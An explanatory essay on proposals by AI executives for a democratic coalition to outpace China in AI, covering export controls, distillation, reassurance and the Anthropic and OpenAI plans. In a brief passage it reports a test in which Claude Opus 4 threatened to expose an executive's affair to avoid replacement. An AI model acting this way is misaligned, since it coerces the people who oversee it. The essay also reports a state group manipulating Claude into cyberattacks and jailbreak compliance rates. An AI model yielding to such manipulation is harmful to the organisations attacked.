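# Industry leaders' proposals for a democratic AI coalition to outpace China

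## The proposals, the rivalry and the problem of reassurance

Since 2024 the heads of leading American artificial intelligence companies have urged democratic countries to form a coalition, stay ahead of China in AI and use that lead to set the terms on which others get the technology. The best-known proposals are from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei also wants the United States to reach some understanding with China on AI safety, and by the autumn of 2026 he wanted the whole industry to slow down. Outpacing China is hard to reconcile with reassuring it. Beijing would have to believe that a coalition built to stay ahead of it will not one day turn against it, and would have to accept this assurance from company executives, who have no authority over armed forces or treaties.

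### The companies and what they compete over

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes the rival Claude models. Together with Google DeepMind, they are the main American developers of frontier AI, the most capable models of their time. Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. When he appeared in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, his interviewer raised the cynic's view that the mission is all marketing.

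The Chinese rivals, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and ByteDance, have far less private funding. The 2026 Stanford AI Index, which Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites, put private AI investment in 2025 at nearly $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed investment.

Most of that money buys computing power, or compute, mostly in the form of specialised chips. Companies need compute to train AI models and run them for customers, and for more than a decade models have improved fairly predictably as developers added more of it. Even the United States lacks the full supply chain for the chips, as Sebastian Mallaby pointed out in CFR's *The AI Trilemma*. American firms such as Nvidia design them, factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones, and those factories depend on Dutch lithography machines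 to print the circuits. The practical reason for a coalition is that China could get around an American sales ban if the Dutch or the Taiwanese kept selling.

Washington uses export controls, which limit sales abroad, to keep the best AI chips and the machines that make them out of China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter controls, cites a forecast that Huawei, the Chinese chip designer, would produce only 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also concedes that the controls leak. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The law also covers the sale of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese company can train its models on American chips in a Southeast Asian data centre. The House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January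 2026 to close that gap, but the Senate had not done so by May.

Distillation is another way around the shortage. A developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, giving it some of the stronger model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. American companies complain that Chinese labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this. In *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, Chan (2026) takes the complaint seriously but thinks the practice is hard to police because it is difficult to tell from legitimate use. He also doubts that distillation alone could have brought Chinese models so close to American ones.

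Most Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A closed model stays on its maker's servers, and customers pay for access. Chan reckons that the Chinese models offer about 90% of the capability of an American one for much less money. That is a problem for any coalition that hopes to recruit members by offering good AI only to them, because a country outside can download something nearly as good. Anthropic also objects to open-weight models on safety grounds, because anyone can remove the safeguards once the parameters are public.

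Nobody knows exactly how large the American lead is, meaning how far in time the best American models are ahead of China's. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated it at several months at least and thought that better policy might extend it to between 12 and 24 months. Then in July Moonshot released Kimi K3. Chan thought it looked almost as good as the best American models and concluded that the gap was smaller than people had thought and perhaps narrowing. On either account, governments would still have to create a commanding lead.

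### From the T-12 to the entente

Proposals for a technology alliance of democracies predate ChatGPT. Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine, the head of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed one in October 2020 in the *Foreign Affairs* article *Uniting the Techno-Democracies* (2020). They called it the T-12, as a colleague explained at a CNAS (2020) event later that month. A separate report by CNAS (2020) listed core members for a similar alliance: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list did not include Taiwan, despite its importance in chipmaking.

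AI was not yet the main worry. Cohen and Fontaine thought China had overtaken the United States in facial recognition, 5G, digital payments and commercial drones, but still counted AI among the American strengths. But the purpose was already recognisable. Fontaine told Heath (2020, *Russia is winning the Arctic long game*) that "probably" only a club could now contain or outpace China's technological ambitions. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre, wanted American allies to help showcase a "democratic way of AI". The Biden administration's early diplomacy echoed such calls, according to *Toward a T12*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

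In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a much more hawkish version of the argument in a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the cleverest humans. Aschenbrenner reasoned that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might then be as decisive as the US-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War, in which the coalition lost 292 dead and Iraq 20,000 to 50,000. He thought such a lead might even let the leading side destroy an enemy's nuclear forces pre-emptively.

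He did not think the American lead was secure. China could already make chips that he considered good enough, though expensive. He expected power to constrain the largest training projects more than chips would, and in ten years China had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. China could also steal the key algorithms, because American labs guarded them badly.

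Aschenbrenner's case for a large lead rests on safety as much as on military power. He argued that if the two sides are two months apart, neither will dare to stop and check that it can control what it is building, whereas a side that is two years ahead can use part of that time to be cautious. He called the alternative, a treaty under which both sides go slowly, "fanciful". Nuclear arms control in the 1980s was stable, he argued, because each side kept thousands of warheads, so cheating by building a few more gained little. With superintelligence, a few months of secret work might win everything, and each government would know that the other was tempted to cheat. He therefore proposed making a deal with China only once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would then offer China noninterference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits, and he expected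 China to accept limits because it would have nothing better to hope for.

If a lead is as decisive as Aschenbrenner believed, the side promising noninterference could break its promise at will. Scholars of international relations call this a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one party will later have both the power and the motive to go back on it. The later proposals have the same problem. China would also have strong reasons to act before the offer arrived. Aschenbrenner saw this danger and gave avoiding last-ditch Chinese attacks as one reason for making the offer.

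Aschenbrenner's technical predictions have held up better than his political ones. Dubach checked the essay in May 2026, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, and found that most of the technical predictions he examined had come true or were on course. But no coordinated democratic coalition had formed, and the US government had loosened its export controls.

The companies' own proposals began a month after the essay:

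- July 2024: Altman, in a *Washington Post* article that Axios (2024) previewed, called for a "U.S.-led global coalition", and Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, quoted his view that between democratic and authoritarian AI there is "no third option".
- October 2024: Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that gains an AI advantage, denies key inputs to adversaries and offers benefits to countries that join.
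- December 2024: Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, urged Washington to work with allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI.
- May 2025: OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, which offers governments data centres and customised versions of ChatGPT.
- May 2026: Anthropic published *2028*, its case for widening the lead over China.
- June 2026: Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, set out a coalition that would share the chip supply chain among its members and deny it to adversaries.
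- September 2026: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities, with coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments as the last of three steps.

The word "entente" is mild, borrowed from the diplomacy of the years before 1914. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark, a critic of the strategy, reports that others use blunter names for it in private, including "hegemony" and "crush China".

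### Security dilemmas and costly signals

In "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how two states that want only to be safe can still end up in an arms race. One state arms to protect itself. Its neighbour cannot be sure of the motive, so it feels less safe and arms too, which the first state takes as a sign of hostility. Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attack is easier than defence and states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

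AI seems to fit the second condition fairly well. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model helped Firefox fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The company also warns that China could have used such a model to penetrate American infrastructure if it had got one first. Both uses rely on the same ability, and outsiders can't easily tell which one a government intends.

Reassurance is an attempt to escape from this by convincing a rival, through words or acts, that one will not exploit its restraint. The end of the Cold War is a good example. For decades Soviet leaders had described their forces in Eastern Europe as defensive. A leader who planned to invade the West would have said the same, so Western governments could learn nothing from the claim. Economists call such a statement cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by making it, whether honest or dishonest.

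In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops. He also said he would withdraw and disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and pull out units equipped for assault river crossings. Because an invader would have needed those divisions, withdrawing them was a costly signal, an act that a party with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating. It gave Western governments evidence of Soviet intentions that the speeches had not.

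Even a costly signal only helps if the other side would rather hold back than win. RAND, an American research organisation, has applied the prisoner's dilemma to the contest between the United States and China over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. Each country may race because it fears that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge. In the textbook version of the game, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so even a government that felt sure of its rival's restraint would race and win.

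Jervis also considered the stag hunt, a game in which cooperation is easier. Each hunter would prefer to catch a stag with the others and chases a hare only if he doubts that they will stay at their posts, so reassurance can change the result. Which game the two governments are playing depends on how dangerous each thinks racing is compared with losing. RAND acknowledges that both might come to judge the dangers of racing greater than the advantage of being first.

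### Whether a company's words say anything about its government

Unlike Gorbachev, who could order Soviet tanks home, Altman and Amodei have no authority over American policy. It is therefore not obvious why anyone in Beijing should treat their essays as evidence of what Washington intends.

China has some reasons to give weight to what the companies say. OpenAI says it runs its programme for other countries "in coordination with the US government", and it announced Stargate, the infrastructure project that includes the programme, alongside President Trump. The companies' writers also have ties to the policy world. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei thanked Fontaine, of the T-12 proposal, for comments on drafts, along with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jason Matheny, who had both put their names to the December 2024 paper on democratic advantage. A reader in Beijing could reasonably take the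 essay as an indication of what one part of the American foreign policy establishment thinks. The companies also build the models, so if one of them actually slows down, that changes what China is worried about, whatever the government says.

However, the companies' statements have been poor predictors of policy, partly because the companies want different things. Amodei has long argued for strict chip controls. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, and then reversed itself. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the reversal took personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued that America gains if China depends on American chips. An analyst in Beijing would have predicted the reversal better from Nvidia's statements than from Anthropic's.

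The gap is just as wide on the technology's dangers. In September 2026, the month Amodei called for a slowdown, Xi Jinping visited Washington. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasted Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said that the technology must develop under human control. On this point Amodei sounded closer to Xi than to Trump. The two governments nevertheless agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) applauded that step and, in the same passage, called for maintaining export controls.

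The companies' interests also make reassurance harder. Export controls and action against distillation hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so Anthropic has little to lose by supporting these measures, and its support is weak evidence of its motives. Its commitment to give outside evaluators employee-like access is better evidence, since a company with something to hide would have more to lose by granting it. But this is evidence only about Anthropic, while a president and Congress would decide what the United States did with a two-year lead, and they may not be the ones in office today.

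## Anthropic's plan for a coalition of democracies

Anthropic's plan began as a few paragraphs in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about curing diseases and reducing poverty. In it, Amodei imagined AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with millions of copies working at ten or more times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase that recurs in most of what Anthropic has since written about China. He was confident that such AI would improve human health but saw no similar reason to expect it to favour democracy. He thought it might well do the opposite, because it makes propaganda and surveillance easier, and that people who wanted it to help free societies would have to fight for that.

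### The bargain of October 2024

The entente was Amodei's "current guess" at how to win that fight, and he credited the idea to a forthcoming RAND paper of the same name. The democracies would start by securing their chip supply and building bigger models quickly, while blocking or delaying their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. He hoped this would put them clearly ahead, even if only temporarily.

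The democracies would then use their lead to achieve military superiority, which Amodei called the stick. The carrot was a share in the benefits of powerful AI, which the coalition would offer to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries accepted, the worst adversaries would become isolated. Eventually they too would be better off if they gave up competing with the democracies, because they would receive the benefits and not have to fight a stronger enemy.

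Amodei loosely compared this to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 programme. The United States supplied other countries with research reactors, fuel and training, and they promised to use them only for peaceful purposes. But India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied on the same condition. A coalition that shared AI could keep more control than Eisenhower did, because the owner of a closed model can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a reactor stays where it is built. For the same reason, a country that accepted the offer would depend on the coalition's continued goodwill.

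Amodei thought that if all this worked, the democracies might turn their lead into a durable advantage and bring about an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. He also hoped that democratic governments could use better AI to give people in the remaining autocracies information that dictators could not block. Dissidents could carry in their pockets a superhuman AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia.

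This makes the bargain less attractive to the governments it is meant for. In the essay, Amodei promises them peace and prosperity if they stop competing, but a few paragraphs later he hopes that AI will help their citizens remove them from power. He did not say whether accepting the bargain would protect a government from being removed.

### Harder terms in Washington

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering, and Washington worried that export controls had failed. Amodei responded with an essay arguing that they had not. According to extracts in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, he thought access to millions of chips would decide whether the world had one AI power or two. If China could not get them, the United States and its allies might take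 a commanding lead, and might keep it because AI systems can help make better AI systems.

The next month, governments and companies met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, and Anthropic called the result a missed opportunity. It wanted the next summit to give more attention to AI's dangers and its effect on jobs, but the first item on its list was that democracies should lead and that authoritarian countries should not use AI to establish global military dominance. It asked for more work on governing the supply chain. Its statement did not mention the deal for adversaries.

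Amodei told CFR in early 2025 that he supported the dialogue on AI that the Biden administration had begun with China. He was not especially optimistic about it, because neither side was likely to slow down much on a technology with so much economic and military value. He thought the two countries might cooperate in a limited way on the risk of AI systems acting against human interests, and do more if strong evidence appeared that this danger was close.

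In June 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and then its head of policy, told a House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that the United States had to both win the AI race and get safety right (Clark 2025, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*). He argued that AI reflects the society that builds it, so Chinese AI will be authoritarian whatever its engineers want.

His evidence came from Anthropic's own tests of an updated version of R1. The model refused to answer 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while two Claude models refused 13 and 12. When Anthropic had R1 act as an online content moderator, its decisions followed the Chinese Communist Party's known restrictions. It also gave harsher ratings to posts that criticised human rights violations in other countries, including Saudi Arabia, India and the United States. The second test supports Clark's claim about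 politics much better than the first, because a model that answers questions about weapons has weak safeguards, and a careless company in a democracy could release one just as easily.

Clark openly discussed an artificial test of Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4. The model was given information that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and in some runs it threatened to reveal the affair. Models from every major developer had behaved similarly. Clark concluded that America could manage this kind of risk at home but not in China. That is a good reason to worry about Chinese AI, but an American lead does not address the risk. A Chinese company can lose control of a model a year behind the best American one, and someone would still have to persuade the company to be careful.

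By December 2025 the emphasis had moved further towards denial. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, gave a Senate subcommittee a survey of both sides' strengths. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, conceded a good deal to China:

- China added more than 400 gigawatts of net generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States.
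- Its manufacturing and defence industrial base is more than twice as large as America's.
- It produces far more science and engineering graduates.

The best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and their makers produced perhaps a hundred times as many. Chhabra therefore wanted Washington to concentrate on chips and, above all, on the machines that make them. Finished chips can be smuggled or stockpiled, but to keep making advanced chips a country needs a full set of machines, which is very hard to copy. He also asked for allied controls as strict as the American ones, with limits on servicing the machines China already has.

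Chhabra proposed that allies share a common set of voluntary standards for trusted AI. He modelled the idea on the Clean Network, the first Trump administration's campaign to keep Chinese suppliers out of other countries' telecommunications. He expected the standards to strengthen allied markets' preference for American models, which would benefit Anthropic. But the company also turned away paying customers in September 2025, when it stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic means what it says about denial.

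It's less clear how well denial works against a determined state. Chhabra also said that, in the same month, Anthropic had caught a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group did not need an equally capable Chinese model because it had manipulated Claude, an American one, into attacking about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

In his testimony to Congress, Chhabra spoke of "American dominance" and of keeping China behind for as long as possible. He offered China nothing in return, and he did not mention that the plan had once included an incentive for adversaries. Congress had asked about American leadership, so he may simply have been answering the question.

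### Why parity would not be enough

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei explained why he wanted democracies to have better AI than China, even though AI about as good as China's could be enough to prevent conquest. Autocrats today need large numbers of people to watch, arrest and shoot others, and some of those people refuse. Powerful AI could do the work without them. He worried most about millions of armed drones, surveillance that reads every message and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, and propaganda from AI companions that people have used for years. A ruler might also use an AI strategist, a "virtual Bismarck", to coordinate all three.

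Amodei was not sure that nuclear weapons would still deter an attacker, because powerful AI might find ways to locate submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. He accepted that each weapon has a countermeasure, such as drones against drones, but said a country would need comparable AI to build the countermeasures, so the balance of power would still matter. That balance might also be unstable, since whoever is ahead can use their AI to build the next generation and extend their lead.

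He then supposed that the balance held anyway, so that the great powers could not conquer each other. Each could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI of their own. On this argument, parity protects Americans but leaves Chinese people exposed to repression by their own government.

A lead for the democracies would not necessarily protect people living under autocracies. Amodei thought a dominant coalition could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. He suggested that it could refuse to sell them chips, use intelligence services to weaken them from inside, and build an international taboo under which the worst uses of AI would count as crimes against humanity. Refusing to sell chips is the most concrete of these proposals, but it can only slow the most advanced forms of repression. As Amodei himself noted, China was already using AI to watch and control the Uyghurs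 in Xinjiang, and it did so with systems less advanced than the "country of geniuses" he described.

The essay is also more critical of democracies than the testimony was. Amodei ranked those who might use AI to seize power, putting the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with advanced AI second, undemocratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies, including his own, fourth. He compared democracies to an immune system, which fights disease but can turn on the body. He wrote that they should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home altogether.

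Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei wanted a lead that would give democracies time to build AI more carefully. He thought export controls could provide a few years at most, because China would eventually make its own chips. In the same essay he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI untenable, but eight months later he proposed slowing it down himself. He was also sceptical of most international cooperation, except possibly on biological weapons, because even dictators do not want terrorists to have them.

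### The two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, from May 2026, turned these arguments into a programme for the next two years. Anthropic prefers to call the contest a competition rather than a race, because it has no finish line. It divides the competition into four fronts: who builds the most capable models, who adopts them fastest at home, whose technology the rest of the world uses, and who stays politically stable while AI changes the economy. Anthropic considers model capability the most important because it drives much of the rest, but thinks China could still win with slightly worse models if it adopted them faster and sold them more cheaply.

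Anthropic's case for a commanding lead starts with compute. It cites a forecast that Huawei's output will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, which leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Anthropic also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to American compute. This estimate compares the compute available to the two countries, while the Huawei forecast compares the output of two companies.

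Anthropic expects an advantage in chips to grow into a larger advantage in models. Researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so the side with more chips also finds more ways to use them efficiently. As AI models take over more of this research, that side can also run more AI researchers. But the United States already had far more compute and, by Anthropic's own estimate, might be only several months ahead. Anthropic says Chinese companies make up the difference through smuggling, data centres abroad and distillation, and that stopping all this could extend the lead to 12 to 24 months. This is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't show how it gets from a ratio of chips to a number of months.

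In its first scenario, Washington has acted. When American companies release a much better model in 2028, China has nothing like it until 2029 or 2030. Chinese companies sell AI only to a narrow group of autocracies. The lead attracts more partners to the coalition, which expands the market for American AI, and the added strength helps maintain the lead. The United States also gains leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade.

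In the second, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind and have spread quickly through the Chinese state and economy. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries, with models that are second-tier but cheap and good enough. Chinese military hackers have broken into more of the infrastructure that other countries depend on.

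Anthropic's two scenarios have a weakness, which is that policy and outcome change together. Anthropic offers no scenario in which Washington does everything it asks and China stays close anyway, or in which the lead grows and Beijing refuses to talk. The first possibility became more worth considering in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Anthropic could fairly reply that a strong Chinese model is what it expects in its second scenario if the loopholes stay open.

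Anthropic proposes three policies based on this diagnosis. The first is for the United States to close loopholes involving smuggled chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment. The second is to restrict Chinese access to American models and deter distillation, perhaps by clarifying in law that it is illegal and by helping companies share information about attacks. The first policy would help with the second, because copying a model also takes some compute. The third is to promote exports of American AI, so that other countries build on it before Chinese companies can offer an alternative.

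Anthropic also claims that talks with China are most likely to be productive when the United States has a large lead. It argues that a lead gives Washington more influence over AI safety in China and more to bargain with, and that a close race pushes companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly and makes governments afraid to regulate. The first argument depends entirely on how Beijing responds to being behind. The second could be right even if Beijing never agreed to anything, because it concerns American behaviour as much as Chinese.

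Anthropic supports modest talks with Chinese experts about shared risks, and it has evidence of safety problems they could discuss. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI developers had published any results from safety evaluations, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When the US government's AI testing centre used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

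### Sharing inside, denying outside

The May paper has much more to say about American policy than about the coalition. A month later, in the fifth section of *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei described what members would actually do together:

- They would share chips and chipmaking machines freely with each other and deny them to adversaries.
- They would coordinate their safety rules, so that a company could satisfy compatible standards everywhere, and work together against terrorists and other criminals who misuse AI.
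- They would spread the economic benefits of AI, for instance by harmonising the approval of new drugs.
- They would defend each other, with joint efforts on cyberdefence, drones, secure computing and intelligence.
- They would reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home.
- They would coordinate economic support if AI caused mass unemployment, since such crises can spread across borders.

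The rule about chips gives the other five their force. Any group of countries could agree on safety standards or drug approvals, but few could offer their partners the chips needed to build and run the best AI. Amodei expected this offer to become more valuable each year. He thought an army three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. If he is right, the coalition could put outsiders at a disadvantage without threatening them, just by keeping the chips to itself while AI improved. He wanted the coalition to grow in stages, making membership steadily more attractive and the disadvantages of staying out clear.

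The conditions for joining had changed since 2024, when countries were to support a strategy of promoting democracy. The coalition would now begin with like-minded democracies but also welcome "less naturally aligned" countries that met its standards. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Ideally the whole world would join, but if it did not, the coalition would be in the best position to contain and outcompete regimes that stayed committed to repression.

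Amodei set demanding standards for membership. He wanted members to coordinate on the rules he was proposing for the United States, which include compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block their release. Members would also need safeguards against their own governments similar to those he recommended, which include a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home and an end to American agencies buying personal data from private companies for mass analysis. He was asking Congress to adopt these measures, but it had not yet done so in June 2026, so on a strict reading the United States did not meet the standards itself.

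### The offer to three kinds of outsider

The plan would affect countries very differently. A middle-income democracy with no chip industry would get the best terms. The coalition would offer it chips, faster access to new medicines and help with defence. In return, it would have to adopt the safety rules, accept the limits on its own government and help keep chips away from China.

It is less clear what would happen if the same country stayed neutral. In one sentence Amodei proposed denying the supply chain to everyone outside the coalition, but in the next paragraph only to adversaries. Neutral countries would have less reason to join if the coalition sold them chips freely, but if it refused, they would have a strong reason to buy from Huawei, which is how China gains its foothold in Anthropic's second scenario. Anthropic's third policy, promoting American AI around the world, is more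 consistent with selling to them.

An undemocratic country with large data centres would be a harder case. In January Amodei had warned that such a government could seize the data centres on its territory and use the AI inside for its own ends. The June essay would let it in if it met the standards. A monarchy that spies on its critics would therefore have to accept limits on surveillance to get chips. The coalition would also need a way to verify compliance, which Amodei did not propose.

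Almost all the plan's definite measures on China are restrictions. China would get no advanced chips, chipmaking machines or data centres. If Congress and the administration followed Anthropic's advice, Chinese companies also could not rent American chips abroad or use the best American models. In return, the 2024 essay offered China the benefits of AI and freedom from the threat of a superior enemy, and the 2026 essay offers it membership of the coalition in principle. China would receive these benefits only after changing course, though the restrictions would begin at once.

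### Admission, conditions and an end date

None of Anthropic's texts explains who would admit members. Amodei wrote about coordination among sovereign states, but did not mention votes, a secretariat or a procedure for expelling a country that broke the rules. In practice the United States would have the most influence, because American companies design most of the chips.

One precedent for this is the diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days. The rule let close allies buy chips freely, shut out China and Russia, and limited exports to a middle group of countries. Amodei told CFR that he was a big supporter of the rule, and pointed out that the middle group could still have very large numbers of chips if the companies hosting them guaranteed that they were not working for China. That group included Poland and Switzerland, although both are democracies. The Trump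 administration scrapped the rule in May 2025. If a coalition relied on such rules, any new US administration could change its members' access to chips.

The conditions for China are just as vague. *Machines of Loving Grace* asks adversaries to give up competing with democracies, which could mean anything from abandoning military AI to closing DeepSeek. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) places Amodei's essays among strategies in which a US-aligned coalition gets ahead and then uses diplomatic pressure to bring others into a non-proliferation regime. On that reading, China would have to stop developing the most powerful AI, and inspectors would presumably verify that it had. Amodei has not described such an arrangement.

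The June essay implies a different condition, that China reject AI-powered repression, which would mean dismantling much of its surveillance state. In January Amodei had gone further, suggesting that autocracy may not be an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. If that were the condition, the Communist Party could meet it only by giving up power.

Export controls can serve as leverage only if the target country knows what would end them. Anthropic has not named anything China could do to have the chip controls lifted. Amodei wrote in January that he would oppose selling chips to China even if powerful AI were much further away, because China will build its own chip industry whatever America does. That may well justify the controls, but it gives Beijing no incentive to change its behaviour.

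It is also unclear how long the lead is meant to last. In 2024 Amodei said that even a temporary advantage would be enough, but he also hoped for a durable one. In early 2025 he expected China to close the gap in chips over ten or twenty years. By January 2026 he thought that controls could delay China's progress towards powerful AI by a few years at most. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the lead is still growing. A government might accept a few years at a disadvantage, especially if the other side used the time to make AI safer, but it would find permanent inferiority much harder to accept.

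The length of the lead also matters because Anthropic wants to use it both for safety work and to persuade Beijing to negotiate. If the coalition is 18 months ahead and spends 12 of them on testing and safety research while China carries on, its lead shrinks to six months, and it loses most of the advantage that was supposed to bring Beijing into negotiations. Amodei wanted democracies to be more careful while still moving fast enough to win comfortably. That would leave only part of the lead for safety, and he has not said how much.

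## OpenAI's plan to export democratic AI

OpenAI also wants democracies to stay ahead of China, but its plan depends less on keeping chips from rivals than on getting American AI into as many other countries as possible. Altman set out the idea in "Who will control the future of AI?", which the *Washington Post* published on 25 July 2024. He feared that if authoritarian governments took the lead, they would keep the medical and scientific benefits to themselves. Axios quoted his warning that they would also make American companies hand over their users' data, and use AI to spy on their own citizens or build cyberweapons.

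Altman wanted the United States to lead a coalition of like-minded countries. He thought it had to get four things right, which Business Insider's *Sam Altman says the US has to do 4 things* (2024) summarised at the time:

- AI companies should protect their models and training data from theft.
- The United States should build many more data centres and power plants.
- Washington should adopt a clear trade policy for AI, settling how it applies export controls and which chips, data and code can go into data centres abroad.
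- Countries should find new ways to agree on norms for AI, with a role for poorer nations.

Altman accepted export controls as one part of a trade policy meant to bring countries into the coalition. He expected the American lead in AI to make it easier to recruit them, because governments everywhere wanted the technology. He also suggested a fund to help countries that followed democratic rules for AI build their own computing capacity. He thought the United States would have to keep talking to China.

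GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* found Altman's proposals more detailed than his earlier ones, but with an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* agreed with him about cybersecurity and clear export controls but considered them insufficient. Both criticisms had merit, because only the fourth requirement might limit what AI companies build, and it was the vaguest of the four.

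### What each side puts in

In May 2025 OpenAI acted on the idea by launching OpenAI for Countries. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure*, the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, traced the programme to the Paris summit that February, after which several countries wanted their own version of Stargate. Stargate is the $500 billion programme of American data centres that OpenAI announced with Oracle and SoftBank, starting in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI hoped to agree ten projects abroad in the first phase of OpenAI for Countries.

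Under the standard offer, OpenAI helps a country build a data centre within its borders so that sensitive data can stay there. It adapts ChatGPT to the local language and culture for use in health care, education and public services. It also puts money into a fund for local start-ups. The partner country contributes to the fund and the data centre, and invests in Stargate's sites in the United States.

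The partner country's investment makes this an unusual export. Countries that buy aircraft, for example, do not normally help pay for the manufacturer's next factory. The partner may earn a return, but OpenAI also gains capital for the computing power it needs at home. The company presented the investment as a contribution to American leadership and to a "growing network effect", in which each new country makes the system more useful to the others.

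The US government has a larger role than the coordination OpenAI describes. OpenAI can negotiate with any government, but in practice Washington decides which of them can have a large data centre. Such a centre needs many thousands of advanced chips, and American companies need a licence to ship them to many of the countries that might want one. In a paper on the programme's security, published ten days after the launch, OpenAI said it was in contact with the officials who oversee export controls.

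### Two meanings of "democratic"

At the launch, OpenAI defined democratic AI as AI whose development and use protect "long-standing democratic principles". It gave three examples: people should be free to choose how they work with AI and direct it, governments should not be able to use it to amass control, and there should be a free market with real competition. All three concern what happens inside a country once it has the technology.

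The security paper instead sets out three guiding principles for OpenAI: to stay ahead in the technology, to bring many countries into a coalition behind "U.S.-built democratic AI", and to ensure that the best data centres are on American soil.

The phrase "U.S.-built" adds a criterion about where AI is made to the one about how it is used. Anyone can establish that an American company built a model, but finding out whether a foreign ministry is using it to amass control would take inspections, which OpenAI did not propose in either document. It also did not ask partners to hold elections or protect the press. Anthropic's coalition would, at least on paper, ask more of its members, including safeguards against their own governments.

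In OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), a paper for European readers, Lehane wrote that the United States and Europe had spread democratic values by building the world's "financial rails". He wanted them to use the demand for AI infrastructure in the same way, so that other countries would adopt their AI and not China's "autocratic version". But plenty of dictatorships have used the dollar without becoming democratic, and because they used it, Washington could punish some of them by cutting them off. If AI follows the same pattern, exporting it will give the United States influence over other governments without necessarily changing how they treat their citizens.

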